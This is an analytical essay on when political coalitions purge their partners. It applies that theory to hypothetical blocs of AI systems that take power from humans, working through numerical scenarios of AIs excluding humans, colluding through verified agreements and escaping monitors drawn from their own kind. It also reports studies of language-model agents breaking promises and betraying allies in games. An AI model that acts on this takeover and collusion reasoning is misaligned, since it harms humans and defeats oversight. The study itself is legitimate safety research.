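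Disloyalty is harder to observe than strength, because rulers accuse the people they remove of it. In Iraq, Ahmed Hassan al-Bakr took power in 1968 with two generals, Hardan al-Tikriti and Salih Ammash. Saddam Hussein, who had played a minor part in the coup, convinced al-Bakr that al-Tikriti was planning another one. Al-Bakr dismissed al-Tikriti, who was assassinated in Kuwait a year after going into exile, and later sent Ammash abroad as an ambassador. The two generals had looked like al-Bakr's strongest partners, but it was Saddam who forced him to resign in 1979 and replaced him.

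In Chile, the heads of the armed forces who seized power in 1973 agreed to decide unanimously and to take turns as chairman. Augusto Pinochet, the army chief and first chairman, coerced the others into giving up rotation and replacing unanimity with majority rule, which removed the veto that might have protected each of them. Gustavo Leigh, the head of the air force, resisted, and Pinochet expelled him.

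None of these studies records whether the ruler could have held power without the partner he purged. They show that rulers purge partners they fear, but not whether surplus partners are more likely to be purged.

### Trading a coup for a civil war

An expelled partner who has followers outside the capital may be able to fight back. In *The Enemy Within*, Roessler (2011) studied this problem in sub-Saharan Africa, using data on the ethnic groups in government and the ethnicity of coup and rebellion leaders. Rulers were significantly more likely to exclude the groups of their former co-conspirators than to exclude other groups in government. In the first three years after exclusion, those groups were sixteen times more likely to rebel than when they had been at the top of the regime.

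Roessler argues that rulers accept this danger because a coup is a more immediate threat. Partners who share control of the army cannot be sure the others won't use it to seize power, so each builds a personal following for protection, which alarms the rest. A summary of his 2016 book by the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) adds a reason closer to Riker's. Including more groups lowers the risk of civil war but dilutes the benefits of those already in power, which makes them more likely to attempt a coup.

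The sixteenfold difference probably overstates the effect of expulsion, since rulers are most likely to expel partners who already seem ready to fight. But in some cases expulsion clearly came first. Laurent Kabila's rebel front overthrew Mobutu Sese Seko in Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of Congo, in May 1997 with the help of Rwandan troops, and a Rwandan officer became chief of staff of his army. In July 1998 Kabila ordered the Rwandans to leave. Within days a new rebellion began with Rwanda's support, and the war that followed drew in much of the region. Kabila was trying to escape a partner strong enough to control him, rather than to avoid sharing the spoils with one he didn't need.

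Roessler thinks new rulers purge because they face an especially high risk of a coup, whereas Sudduth finds that the risk is low for rulers who took power in a coup. Both may be partly right, if a ruler fears that his partners will grow stronger and purges them while they still hesitate to move against him.

### Why African cabinets stayed broad

*How Is Power Shared In Africa* (Francois, Rainer and Trebbi 2013, published in 2015) found that cabinets in 15 sub-Saharan countries were broad, whereas they should be narrow if rulers expelled whole groups whenever they could. The paper identified the ethnicity of more than 90% of about 4,000 ministers from independence to 2004. For every additional 10 percentage points of the population that a group represented, its share of cabinet posts was about 7.7 points higher. The leader's own group received about 11 points more, or roughly two ministries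 besides the leadership in an average cabinet of 25. The most powerful ministries were shared out in much the same way.

They explain this with a model in which a leader faces two threats. Groups left out of government may start a revolution, so the leader must include enough of them to deter one. Members of the government may attempt a coup, so each must receive enough to deter him. How much a member must receive depends on what he would gain as leader. A leader has to share with the elite of his own ethnic group, so a plotter from a large group would have to share with more people. Members of large groups therefore accept less per head, and every leader prefers to include them. The smallest groups are included only when one of their own is the leader.

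In this model the leader includes only as many people as he needs to deter a revolution, which is close to the size principle. The coalitions are broad because that number is large, not because the leader tolerates surplus partners. Nobody can observe the number directly, so Francois and colleagues estimated it from the cabinets themselves.

The finding also has limits as evidence about expulsion. A ruler can replace a powerful minister with a weaker one from the same group, and the cabinet will look just as balanced as before. The 15 countries also do not include Sudan, Rwanda or Burundi, which are among the best-known cases of ethnic exclusion. Paine finds less inclusion in authoritarian regimes worldwide. In 34% of regime-years between 1945 and 2010, at least a quarter of the population belonged to politically relevant ethnic groups that had no posts in the central government.

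### Rebel alliances in Afghanistan and Bosnia

Rebel groups often face the same choice before anyone has won. In *Alliance Formation in Civil Wars* (2012), Fotini Christia argues that armed groups in wars with several sides look for a coalition just large enough to win, so that they can expect a good share of power afterwards. In her account, groups change partners as the balance of power shifts, and leaders then justify the new alliance on ethnic, religious or historical grounds.

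Afghan factions changed alliances many times in the 1990s. When the communist government fell in April 1992, the mainly Tajik party of Ahmad Shah Massoud held Kabul with an Uzbek militia under Abdul Rashid Dostum and the Hazara party Wahdat. Their main opponent was Gulbuddin Hekmatyar's largely Pashtun party. Wahdat had gone over to Hekmatyar by the end of 1992, and Dostum followed in January 1994. After the Taliban captured Kabul in September 1996, Massoud, Dostum and Wahdat allied again. The factions' ethnicity and religion had not changed, so they cannot explain the timing of these moves.

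However, these weaker groups chose to leave before a stronger partner could discard them. This suggests that the fear of losing a share after victory can break up a coalition early. Their moves also make it hard to tell whether any alliance was the right size to win, since no alliance won between 1992 and 1996.

Bosnia fits the theory less well. Muslims and Croats fought together against the Serbs in 1992 and then fought each other in 1993, when Serb forces held about 70% of the country. Neither could expect to win without the other, so each was turning on a partner it still needed. They allied again in March 1994, but under pressure from the United States. Meanwhile, a Muslim faction around Bihać, led by Fikret Abdić, had sided with the Serbs against the Muslim-led government. Christia attributes such splits to local leaders abandoning a losing side, which is plausible but has little to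 do with the size of a winning coalition.

### What famous purges leave out

Historians write more about Stalin than about rulers whose colleagues retired in peace, so the famous cases exaggerate how often winners expel their partners, and exaggerate even more how often they kill them. Goldring and Matthews found that about one member in ten was purged, and Sudduth found purges in one leader-year in ten.

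Baturo and Olar warn that researchers may overlook less dramatic removals in favour of those that are easy to observe. Goldring and Matthews, for instance, did not count Babrak Karmal of Afghanistan as purged when his rivals sent him to Prague as ambassador, because he kept a seat on the party's Central Committee. A ruler who wants to remove a surplus partner with little trouble would probably rather make him an ambassador than execute him, so the kind of expulsion closest to Riker's argument may be the hardest to find.

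Histories of purges also concentrate on rulers who won, but insiders often expel the ruler. According to a count by Milan Svolik, cited by Egorov and Sonin, coups removed 205 of 303 authoritarian rulers between 1945 and 2002. The ruler is usually the strongest member of the coalition, so this supports the idea that strength alone does not protect anyone.

Egorov and Sonin conclude that "winner-take-all" is a misleading description of authoritarian politics, which more often involves a balance between factions that cannot defeat one another. They apply this even to Stalin's last decade, citing historians who find that he had to build a temporary coalition before he could act. Their main evidence for the general claim is the study of African cabinets and a later study of elites in Africa and China, both co-written by Francesco Trebbi. The African study measures how many posts each group holds,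 so a balance between groups may last for decades while the individuals who represent them change.

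## Whether AI systems that had excluded humans would then expel one another

Several companies are developing advanced AI systems, so if AI systems ever took power from humans, more than one might hold it. An *AI bloc* is a group of distinct AI systems that act together to take or hold power. Once in power, its members would have to decide whether to keep partners they no longer needed. No AI bloc has ever taken power from humans, so the evidence consists of arguments, models and comparisons with human history.

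The debate involves two claims, and both could be false. The first is that AI systems would leave humans alone because each would fear being excluded next. The second is that AI systems that did exclude humans would then expel their own weakest members. If AI systems were confident that they were safe from one another, fear would not stop them from excluding humans, and no further expulsions would follow.

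### Why AI systems might fear being next

In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi proposes letting AI systems earn wages and own property. He works for Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI laboratories. He thinks owning property would give future systems with lasting goals a reason to leave human property alone, even if human labour had become worthless. If AI systems seized everything humans owned, each would have to worry that the others might seize its property next.

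Assadi compares humans in that position to Alaskans, who he estimates own about a trillion dollars in wealth, excluding federal property. The other 49 states could amend the US Constitution to take it, and they would easily win a war. He thinks they don't mainly because people elsewhere would then fear for their own property and stop working and investing. His historical example is War Communism, under which the Bolsheviks nationalized industry and requisitioned grain between 1918 and 1921. By his figures, industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%.

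Russia was fighting a civil war in those years, so the figures overstate the effect of the seizures. The Bolsheviks also took property from people who were producing things. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, a podcast interview, the host Daniel Filan objected that property rights are useful because they encourage productive work, so AI systems would have little reason to respect the property rights of humans who produced nothing.

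Assadi answered by imagining three grades of AI system. The weakest would see humans lose their property once humans were no longer useful. These systems would expect to become obsolete too, while still owning what they had earned, so they would not want a rule that let others take the property of the useless. Even the strongest systems might hold back if they expected the weaker ones to respond with a general strike.

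In *Eigenism*, Dan Hendrycks (2026) argues that an AI system that discards outdated partners helps to establish a rule that others may later apply to it, because "[t]oday's frontier AI is tomorrow's legacy model." Discarding them also shows other AI systems that the system's commitments last only while it is the stronger party. Hendrycks acknowledges that a bad reputation is rarely an absolute deterrent.

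The fear of being expelled next deters AI systems from seizing human property most effectively when humans own little. Suppose humans hold 4% of all wealth, and AI systems that seized it would divide it in proportion to what they already have. Each system's wealth would grow by about 4%, so a system that cares only about its expected wealth should leave humans alone if the seizure would raise its own risk of losing everything by more than 4 percentage points. If humans held a third of all wealth, each system's wealth would grow by 50%, and the added risk would have to exceed 33 points to deter it.

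This calculation concerns the risk added by excluding humans. An outdated AI system may be in danger from stronger ones whether or not AI systems excluded humans earlier. Hendrycks's point makes that danger credible, but it doesn't show that sparing humans would reduce it. Sparing them would reduce it only if later systems treated the exclusion of humans as a precedent for excluding AI systems.

### Whether excluding humans would set a precedent

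Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superhuman AI to be catastrophic for humanity, doubt that AI systems that had excluded humans would then expel one another. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they point out that nobody calls a man a thief for taking eggs from a hen in his barn. Two AI systems could likewise respect each other's property without regarding humans as owners. They also imagine a city whose laws give mice most of the property and all the big decisions, and expect that the human residents would soon hold nearly all the power anyway.

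Racial slavery is a historical example of such a boundary. For generations, courts in the American South protected white people's property, including their ownership of other people, while the law denied enslaved people any property. Slaveholders did not conclude that they would be excluded next. When the exclusion widened, it still followed race. In 1859, for example, Arkansas ordered free Black people to leave the state, while poor white people kept their rights.

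Assadi's example is Martin Niemöller, the German pastor who wrote the well-known lines about not speaking out when "they" came for others. Niemöller first supported Hitler but turned against the regime when it began to target Christians of Jewish ancestry, including members of his congregation. He later spent almost eight years in prison and concentration camps. His case shows that a regime that strips some people of their rights can become dangerous to its early supporters. But the regime targeted those Christians by applying its racial line more strictly than he had expected, so the case does not show that such lines are unstable.

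Assadi doubts that AI systems would divide the world into AI and humans, when they could form mixed coalitions. He also argues that even a much more sophisticated party does not expropriate a less sophisticated one when both belong to the same legal system. Amazon does not seize the stock of a man selling ice cream on a beach, although he could hardly understand how the company works. But Amazon is subject to courts and police that it doesn't control, whereas an AI bloc that had taken power would control them.

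Filan asked why people kill pigs without worrying that AI systems might later treat humans the same way. Assadi replied that animals do not respect one another's lives either. He added that most people have never thought about how future AI systems might judge them, while AI systems will know that more capable ones are coming. The first reply seems weak, because Assadi's argument depends on the strong fearing those who are stronger still, and whether the victim respects others' lives doesn't affect that fear.

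Assadi accepts that a clear boundary between humans and AI systems would be dangerous. He thinks the colonization of Tasmania is the closest historical conquest to a total expropriation that was profitable for the conquerors. The settlers met a small, long-isolated society with which they shared no laws. He infers that humans would be most at risk if a separate and very powerful society of AI systems appeared suddenly, and less at risk if many kinds of AI system developed gradually inside organizations that also included people. He adds that denying AI systems rights would make the boundary sharper, since slave revolts have sometimes ended in indiscriminate massacres of free people.

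A clear boundary between humans and AI systems would thus make it easier to exclude humans. It would also make later expulsions from the AI bloc less likely, since every AI system would be on the protected side. But the bloc could draw the line elsewhere. Assadi considers three rules that might replace present property law: rights for a single superintelligent system, for systems with a superhuman ability to coordinate, or for all AI systems. Under the second rule, AI systems without that ability would lose their rights along with humans.

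### Three AI systems and humans

In the theory of Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, players ignore precedent and consider only who will have the power to expel them next. The theory is about human rulers, but the same procedure can be applied, with invented numbers, to AI systems. Expulsion again takes more than half of the total power, and nobody can make a binding promise or return after being expelled.

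Suppose three AI systems have powers of 3, 4 and 5, and humans act together with a power of *h*. Power means whatever would decide a conflict, such as weapons, computing hardware and control of infrastructure. The table shows who remains when every player looks ahead, leaving out cases in which two sides have equal power.

| Humans' power (*h*) | Who remains | Who loses |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 | Systems 3, 4 and 5 | Humans |
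| 1 to 5 | Humans and systems 3 and 4 | System 5 |
| 5 to 12 | Systems 3, 4 and 5 | Humans |
| More than 12 | Humans | All three systems |

If humans have power *h* = 6, the total is 18 and a group needs more than 9 to exclude the rest. The three systems have 12 between them, so they exclude humans, and their shares rise from 17%, 22% and 28% to 25%, 33% and 42%. Like the human players with the same powers, they would not then expel one another. The systems with powers 3 and 4 could instead form a lasting coalition with humans, but they would get only 23% and 31%.

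If *h* is 2, systems 3 and 4 do better in a coalition with humans than in one with system 5. The humans and these two systems have 9 of the 14, and no member has more than half of that, so their coalition is safe. System 3 gets 33% instead of 25%, and system 4 gets 44% instead of 33%. They expel system 5, and the humans' share rises from 14% to 22%.

If *h* is 0.5, humans are too weak to replace system 5. In a coalition of humans and systems 3 and 4, system 4 would have more than half of the total (4 of 7.5) and could expel the others. System 3 therefore prefers to keep system 5, and the three systems exclude humans. This increases each system's share by only about 4%, so a fairly small loss of output would leave them worse off.

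In both cases where the AI systems exclude humans, they do not then expel one another. Fear of being expelled next protects members of the AI bloc but not humans. Where humans survive alongside AI systems, they do so because the weaker systems need them as a counterweight to the strongest one. More power does not always improve humans' position, because with a power of 6 they are the strongest player and the others combine against them.

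The result depends on AI systems thinking more than one step ahead. If *h* is 0.5 and each system considers only its share after the next expulsion, system 4 ends up alone, as player 4 did. People in laboratory games needed practice before they came close to the far-sighted strategy. Tests of current language models offer some evidence about how far ahead AI systems think, but those models may reason very differently from systems able to take power.

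The calculation also assumes that the stronger side always wins. In Polborn and Polborn's model, where the weaker side has some chance, three players with powers of 3, 4 and 5 were unsafe at every setting described earlier. AI systems would therefore be more likely to fight after excluding humans if the weaker side often won. The calculation also treats humans as a single player, although some governments or companies might side with particular AI systems.

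### When one system grows faster than its partners

Suppose the three systems have excluded humans and system 5's power then grows from 5 to 8. It now has 8 of the total 15 and expels both partners. Any growth beyond 7 would be enough, which is a gain of more than 40% if the others' power stays the same. Systems 3 and 4 had good reason to keep system 5 before it grew, but they can no longer stop it.

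If systems 3 and 4 foresee the growth while humans still have a power of 6, they do better to join the humans and expel system 5 first. They then get 23% and 31% in a coalition that lasts, rather than 25% and 33% in one that is about to end. If humans have a power of only 0.5, foreseeing the growth does not help system 3, because it loses everything to system 5 if it waits and to system 4 if it helps remove system 5.

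The calculation does not require the fourth player to be human, so the table also shows what happens when a new AI system joins a bloc that has already excluded humans. If the newcomer has a power of 2, systems 3 and 4 use it to replace system 5. If it has a power of 6, the three older systems expel it, and if it has more than 12, it expels them. Each significant new model could therefore change which systems are safe from expulsion.

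Whether a bloc of AI systems would last probably depends most on the pace of AI progress. A bloc whose members kept the same relative power could last indefinitely, while one that kept producing stronger systems would repeatedly have to choose between removing a newcomer and submitting to it. The members could agree to slow development to protect their positions, but each would gain by secretly breaking the agreement.

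Assadi expects AI systems to gain power gradually. Whether they do depends partly on whether AI that improves its own software makes progress accelerate. That can happen if each doubling of cumulative research effort more than doubles software efficiency. Assadi thinks there is about a 50% chance that this has been true in recent AI history. But past progress also relied on more computing hardware and data, which would not grow much during a rapid acceleration, so he puts the chance of such an acceleration at 5–10%. He describes the underlying estimates as extremely noisy. If one system did get far enough ahead to defeat everyone else by itself, it would not need to keep the trust of any partners.

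Aydin Mohseni (2026) analyses the same kind of problem between humans and AI in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*. In his model, humans can either stop developing more independent AI today or accept the bargain that will follow once AI is stronger. If AI cannot commit itself to good terms in advance, humans may stop even though both sides would gain from continuing. He concludes that people should build any means of binding AI to later terms while they can still stop development. Systems 3 and 4 would be in the same position toward system 5, except that they might have no way to halt its growth.

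Rapid progress also matters for Assadi's argument, since AI systems would fear obsolescence only if new systems kept replacing old ones. If the old ones could upgrade themselves, they would have less reason to protect the obsolete. Assadi replied to Filan that humans might then be upgraded too. Filan thought upgrading humans would probably be harder, because developers could design AI systems to be easy to upgrade, but nobody designed the human brain that way.

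### Whether AI systems could trust one another's promises

All of this assumes that AI systems cannot make binding agreements, but Yudkowsky and Soares think they probably could. AI systems might inspect one another's minds to check for honesty, or redesign themselves so that others could verify their honesty. Two systems might also jointly build a third that both trusted to represent their interests. Humans could not take part, because they could not tell a trustworthy design from a fraudulent one.

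Assadi doubts that any of this would remove the problem completely. Neural networks are opaque even to themselves, he writes, so sharing their internal parameters would not necessarily reveal what they intend. One party might plant a hidden weakness in a jointly built enforcer, which he calls a treaty bot. Less capable systems might be unable to inspect the bot properly, which would leave them in the position Yudkowsky and Soares expect humans to occupy.

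The evidence so far supports neither side strongly. Maria Sekatskaya's *Against Coercion* (2026) cites research by Gurnee and colleagues that decoded some concepts from the internal workings of Claude models before the models produced any text. In some cases the researchers could see that a model had identified a test scenario as fictional. Detecting such a concept is much easier than checking whether a system will keep a promise when its circumstances change.

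*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* suggests that AI systems could agree to build a single successor whose goals were a weighted sum of their own, and hand it all their resources. If the weights were proportional to power, the goals of systems 3, 4 and 5 would count for 25%, 33% and 42%. No system could then expel another, because none would hold separate power. Each might try to rig the successor in its own favour while they were building it, but the essay argues that they would overcome this problem, since humans sometimes manage to make international treaties.

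It also argues that AI systems might not need to inspect one another, because better reasoners reason in increasingly similar ways and each system could predict the others from its own thinking. If one system decided to help exclude humans and then cheat its partners, the others would have reached the same decision. None could trust the rest, and they would all lose the gains from cooperating. Each would therefore choose to divide the gains honestly, knowing that the others would do the same.

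This argument is most convincing for systems in similar positions. Two systems with powers of 3 and 8 could reason identically and both conclude that the stronger can expel the weaker without suffering for it. To reassure the weaker system, the stronger would have to be one that keeps its promises even then, and the weaker would need some way to know this. Similar reasoning may help the weaker system predict what the stronger will do, but it doesn't guarantee that the stronger will keep its promises.

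A commenter on the essay objected that AI systems with different selfish goals would conflict with one another as well as with humans. The commenter compared them to the Axis powers, who formed a coalition of necessity and would almost certainly have fought each other if they had won. The West and the Soviet Union did fall out after 1945, but few victorious alliances have broken up as quickly.

Binding agreements would make it easier to exclude humans, since the members of an AI bloc would no longer fear one another. Whether these agreements would also protect the weaker members depends on which members can make them. Suppose systems 3 and 4 can verify each other's promises, perhaps because they share a design, but cannot verify system 5's. Once humans are gone, systems 3 and 4 have 7 of the 12, so they can expel system 5 and keep 43% and 57% of the spoils. Riker's argument applies again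 because system 4 can now bind itself not to expel system 3, which removes the fear that protected system 5.

### Who would enforce rules among AI systems

Sekatskaya proposes a contract between humans and AI systems instead of relying on control. Under it, AI systems would have a legal right to continue existing and would own their parameters and the computing resources they need. She expects several distinct systems to police one another, because if one tried to take over, the others would share humans' interest in stopping it and would be fast and capable enough to do so.

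This resembles the case in which humans and the two weaker systems combine against system 5. In that calculation, however, they expel system 5 because they want its share, whether or not it has tried to take over. The coalition also includes humans only while they have enough power to matter, and once they don't, the AI systems could keep the contract among themselves.

Mohseni raises a related objection to relying on law, which is that it only moves the problem to the enforcer. If humans had lost all means of putting pressure on AI systems, a law that still bound those systems would have to be enforced either by another AI system, which would have to care about humans, or by a constraint built into the AI systems themselves.

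He also shows how policing could fail when the police come from the population they monitor. In his model, AI variants spread faster when they keep more resources. Suppose aligned variants, those that care about humans, leave humans 10% of their resources, while misaligned ones leave nothing. Monitors catch half of the misaligned variants and take 40% of the resources of those they catch, so misaligned variants lose 20% on average. Misaligned variants then die out when they are rare.

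But as misaligned variants become more common, they make up more of the monitors, so the chance of detection falls. In this example, the average penalty drops to 10% once misaligned variants are half of the population, and beyond that they take over. The same reasoning should apply to any rule that restrains AI systems to their own disadvantage, including a rule against expelling outdated partners. Mohseni therefore recommends drawing monitors from outside the population they monitor, which might be difficult for an AI bloc that had excluded humans.

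### What the stronger systems would gain by expelling weaker ones

Filan and Assadi also discussed a world in which the strongest AI systems do 60% of the work, weaker ones do 40%, and humans do none. If the strongest systems expelled the weaker ones and took all the output, they would gain unless output fell by more than 40%. Filan pointed out that they could replace much of the lost work by running copies of themselves on the captured hardware; a junta cannot replace an expelled member this way.

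Assadi gave two reasons why the stronger AI systems might not gain from expelling the weaker ones. The weaker systems could destroy their hardware before losing it, since computers are much easier to ruin than land. Small, cheap systems might also remain the best choice for simple, repetitive work, in which case the winners would have to replace those they had expelled. Filan answered that valuable computers would probably be better protected. Neither had much evidence, and both treated the question as open.

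The threat of a strike may also be weaker than Assadi suggests. Mohseni shows that when an AI can buy what it needs from any of several identical groups, each group gets no more than it would without an agreement, even if the supply is essential. Weaker AI systems that can do one another's jobs would be in that position unless they could all hold out together. The ability to coordinate that might help AI systems exclude humans could therefore also help the weaker ones protect themselves.

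Mohseni's model also gives a rough limit on what any partner can demand from an AI that doesn't care about it. Suppose the AI could produce 90% as much without humans, and humans could destroy a further 5% of its potential output in a conflict. The AI would give up at most 15% of the resources to keep the peace. If humans needed 20% to be as well off as before AI existed, no agreement the AI would accept could give them that much. An outdated AI system with few special skills would face a similar limit when dealing with stronger ones.

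The gain from expulsion also depends on who takes the victim's resources. In the case where humans have a power of 6, suppose the AI systems capture that power instead of destroying it. If they divide it in proportion to their own, their relative strength stays the same and the bloc remains safe. But if system 5 captures more than 4 of the 6, it has more than half of the total and can expel the others. Excluding humans could then lead directly to further expulsions, because the partners would be racing to seize the same computers and weapons.

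### If the expelled could come back

If others stored an expelled AI system's parameters, they could run it again later. Hendrycks imagines a future in which AI systems and humans pool resources to preserve and restore outdated minds. Each generation would have reason to maintain this arrangement because it would later need it. Those who had destroyed others could receive less support or none, a penalty that would be easy to enforce because refusing to restore someone saves resources.

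Hendrycks's arrangement might discourage killing, but a milder fate for the expelled would give members less reason to protect a threatened partner, as with Soviet leaders after Beria. It also depends on later, stronger systems choosing to honour it, and the reliability of such promises is in doubt.

Expelled systems might also keep some of their power, for example by keeping copies of themselves on hardware the winners do not control. In the model, this changes the best choice of partners. Suppose humans have a power of 6, excluded players keep all their power, and nobody can offer side payments. The winning coalition with the least power is then humans and system 4, with 10 of the 18 units of power. Neither can win alone while the others remain outside, so neither has reason to expel the other, and system 4 gets 40% instead of the 33% it would get in an AI bloc.

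If excluded humans kept enough power to exploit a conflict among the AI systems, the systems would have reason to stay together, much as Bulgaria's hostility helped keep Serbia and Greece allied after 1913. Removing that threat completely would make it safer for the systems to turn on one another.

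## How language-model agents treat partners they could drop

Researchers have watched current AI systems play games in which players form alliances and remove members, though nobody can yet observe an AI bloc. The players are *language-model agents*, programs in which a language model (an AI system trained on large amounts of text) reads messages and chooses moves.

A clean test of whether language-model agents expel surplus partners would let a winning group expel a member, without requiring it to, and would give the remaining members larger shares of a prize. Three agents with powers of 3, 4 and 5 would be enough, since short-sighted players would expel a member and far-sighted ones would not. Human volunteers have played a game of this kind, but no experiment with language models seems to have used one yet. *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) describes research on how these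 agents form coalitions as "conspicuously absent". Its framework covers agents that choose to change groups, which is closer to leaving than to expulsion.

### Removing members when nobody gains

Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues used a game called Exclusion in *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026). Each game had 9, 12 or 25 agents from three to five families of openly available models, such as Google's Gemma and OpenAI's GPT-OSS. Each round, every agent had to name another agent for removal and send a message to two others. An agent left the game if about two thirds of the agents named it. The whole group won if it shrank to a target size of two to five agents within 20 rounds, or 30 for the largest groups. The researchers ran each version 50 times.

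Exclusion tests how well agents coordinate when instructed to remove one another. The survivors received nothing that the removed agents did not, so they had no winnings to divide.

In some runs of the experiment, agents that had to remove someone saw labels showing which model family they and the others belonged to. They tended to follow the votes of agents with the same label. On a scale from 0 (voting groups are unrelated to labels) to 1 (they match exactly), these runs scored between 0.55 and 0.76, while runs without labels scored at most 0.08. When the researchers gave agents false labels, the groups mostly followed the false ones. Colours also worked as labels, with a score of 0.95 in one version. An AI bloc might therefore split along lines as arbitrary as a name.

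Groups of 12 reached the target less often with accurate labels (50% of runs) than without labels (83%), probably because their votes split between camps. In groups of nine with three agents from each family, any two families had the six votes needed to remove a member of the third, and the target of three would have let all of one family survive. Riker's reasoning suggests that two families would combine, but the study measured whose votes agents followed, not whom they removed, so it can't show whether they did.

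### Leaving one group out of a majority

An experiment in Ali's (2026) *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* is the closest counterpart to Baron and Ferejohn's model of majority bargaining. Three copies of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 each represented a group, with instructions to get it the best payoff. After the representatives exchanged proposals, one of them chose a plan from a list of eight, and all three voted on it. If the vote failed, each group received a fallback payoff.

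In 12 of the games the groups' interests conflicted, but every list of plans included one that would have left all three groups better off than the fallback. Ali ran each game twice under each voting rule, varying how much of the earlier discussion the proposer saw. Under majority rule, 15 of 24 offers passed, and each left at least one group worse off than the fallback. Only two passed under unanimity, and both benefited all three groups.

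Under majority rule the third vote is surplus, and the agents often did without it. This supports the claim that winners recruit no more partners than they need. It does not test whether winners expel surplus partners after victory, because the losing group had never been a partner and the game ended with the vote. Each representative also had one vote, so none was stronger than the others.

Ali then ran 60 games in which a plan needed all three votes, using copies of another model, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B. One representative could publicly request a plan before the proposer chose. The table shows the payoffs in one of these games.

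| Plan | Proposer's group | Requesting group | Third group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback | 41 | 42 | 42 |
| Plan requested | 51 | 58 | 60 |
| Plan offered | 77 | 33 | 71 |
| Another plan on the list | 57 | 47 | 50 |

Under majority voting, the proposer and the third representative could have passed the offered plan and left the requesting group with 33. But the plan needed every vote, so the requesting representative blocked it and everyone got the fallback.

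The model often treated a partner it needed as if it were surplus. Although the proposer was reminded that it needed three votes, it offered a plan that hurt the requesting group in 54 of the 60 games, and all 54 failed. When Ali also displayed how many groups each plan would benefit, that number fell to 29. Agents that make this mistake could lose allies without gaining anything, a possibility that theories of rational coalition-builders leave out.

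Language models bargained less aggressively in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Manning and colleagues, 2025), where they made cautious, concessionary offers that other models usually accepted. But the players were trading rather than voting, so two of them could not impose a deal on a third.

### Broken promises in Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven European powers negotiate in private and then move their armies and fleets simultaneously. Nothing enforces their promises. A player wins alone by capturing more than half of the supply centres, the places that support armies and fleets, so an early ally may later become an obstacle.

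Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, built software that lets general-purpose language models play Diplomacy with full negotiation. In their main comparison, the model under test played France for 20 games, and copies of a small model, Devstral-Small, played the other six powers. Each game ended by game year 1925. A model's score depended on how long it survived, how many centres it held and how early it won.

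Diplomacy is a better test than Exclusion because its rules do not force anyone to attack an ally. But only one player can win, and allies have no common prize to divide. The researchers also did not record whether a player who broke a promise still needed the other side.

One copy of GPT-4o identified the promises in four models' messages, over eight games per model, and another copy checked them against the next orders. The models broke between 35% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) and 51% (Kimi K2) of their promises on average. The table gives the rates by type of promise.

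| Model | Defence, such as a non-aggression pact | Staying neutral | Joining an attack | Supporting another player's units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 34% | 25% | 62% | 74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19% | 10% | 60% | 66% |
| Kimi K2 | 49% | 30% | 62% | 72% |
| Mistral Small | 29% | 23% | 78% | 76% |

Duffy and colleagues suggest that models keep promises that require little of them and break those that limit their freedom. Part of the pattern has a simpler explanation. A player can keep a promise to stay neutral by doing nothing, but a promise of support requires a correct order, and the models often got such orders wrong. The count includes failures to act as broken promises. The first two columns are therefore better evidence of how often models turn on a partner, and in those columns the models kept most of their promises.

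The evidence on whether agents turn on the strongest player is indirect. Players' ratings of their relations with one another usually worsened as a player's forces grew. Every model except Claude Opus 4 also rated the others as more hostile when it held more centres. This is consistent with players combining against a leader, but also with a leader no longer needing allies. The models broke more promises to their immediate neighbours, who are both the most useful early allies and the easiest to attack.

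Duffy and colleagues refer to "sophisticated betrayal timing", but the rates they report are averages over whole games, which do not show whether betrayals became more common as a player approached victory.

Alliances may also hold a strong player back. OpenAI's o3 beat Kimi K2 by 3.1 points when players could not exchange messages, but by a statistically insignificant 0.65 points when they could. The researchers suggest that o3 was reluctant to take territory from its allies. *SPIN-Bench* (2025) reports a similar drop for an earlier OpenAI model, o1, but attributes it to the model being overwhelmed by the volume of messages, which may also explain o3's result. It also found that most models stuck to simple patterns of communication after betrayals instead of changing their strategies.

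Devstral-Small won 3 of 10 games as France with the basic instructions and 9 of 10 with instructions that urged constant attack and called its units "conquistadors". This shows that a few paragraphs of text can change how an agent treats all the other players. It does not show that the model became more willing to betray allies in particular, because the added instructions encouraged aggression in general.

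### Games with only one winner

In *Agent Island* (Murphy, 2026), seven agents play a game modelled on the television programme *Survivor*. In each of five rounds they talk in pairs, make speeches and vote one player out. The eliminated players then choose the winner from the last two. Murphy ran 999 games with 49 models and never used the same model twice in one game.

The rules require five eliminations and reward one player, so Agent Island cannot test whether a group would stop at a size that suited its members. In one published game, three of the last five players formed an alliance and voted out the other two over two rounds. In the theory of Acemoglu and colleagues, three equal members could then have stopped safely, but the rules required one last elimination before anyone could win. One of the three had agreed with each of the others not to vote against them, so it had to break one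 agreement. It voted out the partner with whom it had made a pact in the first round, and told the jury that this showed it put its principles above loyalty. The third member of the alliance won.

Eliminated players vote in the final, which gives survivors some reason to treat them well. Their votes show a preference like the one in Exclusion. When the finalists came from different companies, models were 8.3 percentage points more likely to choose the one made by their own company. The effect was 15.7 points for OpenAI's models and statistically indistinguishable from zero for Anthropic's. Players had anonymous names, so the models may have preferred arguments written in a style like their own.

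Agent Island provides little evidence that players combine against the strongest player. GPT-5.5 won 45% of its games (68 of 152), compared with the 14% expected if every player had an equal chance. However, its opponents could not see which model it was, so they could judge its strength only from what it wrote and how it voted.

Other benchmarks have the same limitation. In the Elimination Game, which SourcePulse's *elimination_game* summarizes, eight models talk in public and private and vote one another out until a jury picks a winner. *A Game of Bots* quotes messages in which players deceive their rivals, including one in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet keeps an alliance secret. A language model picked these examples when asked for the scariest messages in a sample, so they do not show how common deception was. In *The Traitors* (2025), a few agents with secret roles remove other players at night,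 and everyone votes by day on whom to suspect. Players leave that game because of their role or the suspicion they attract, not because their allies have enough votes without them.

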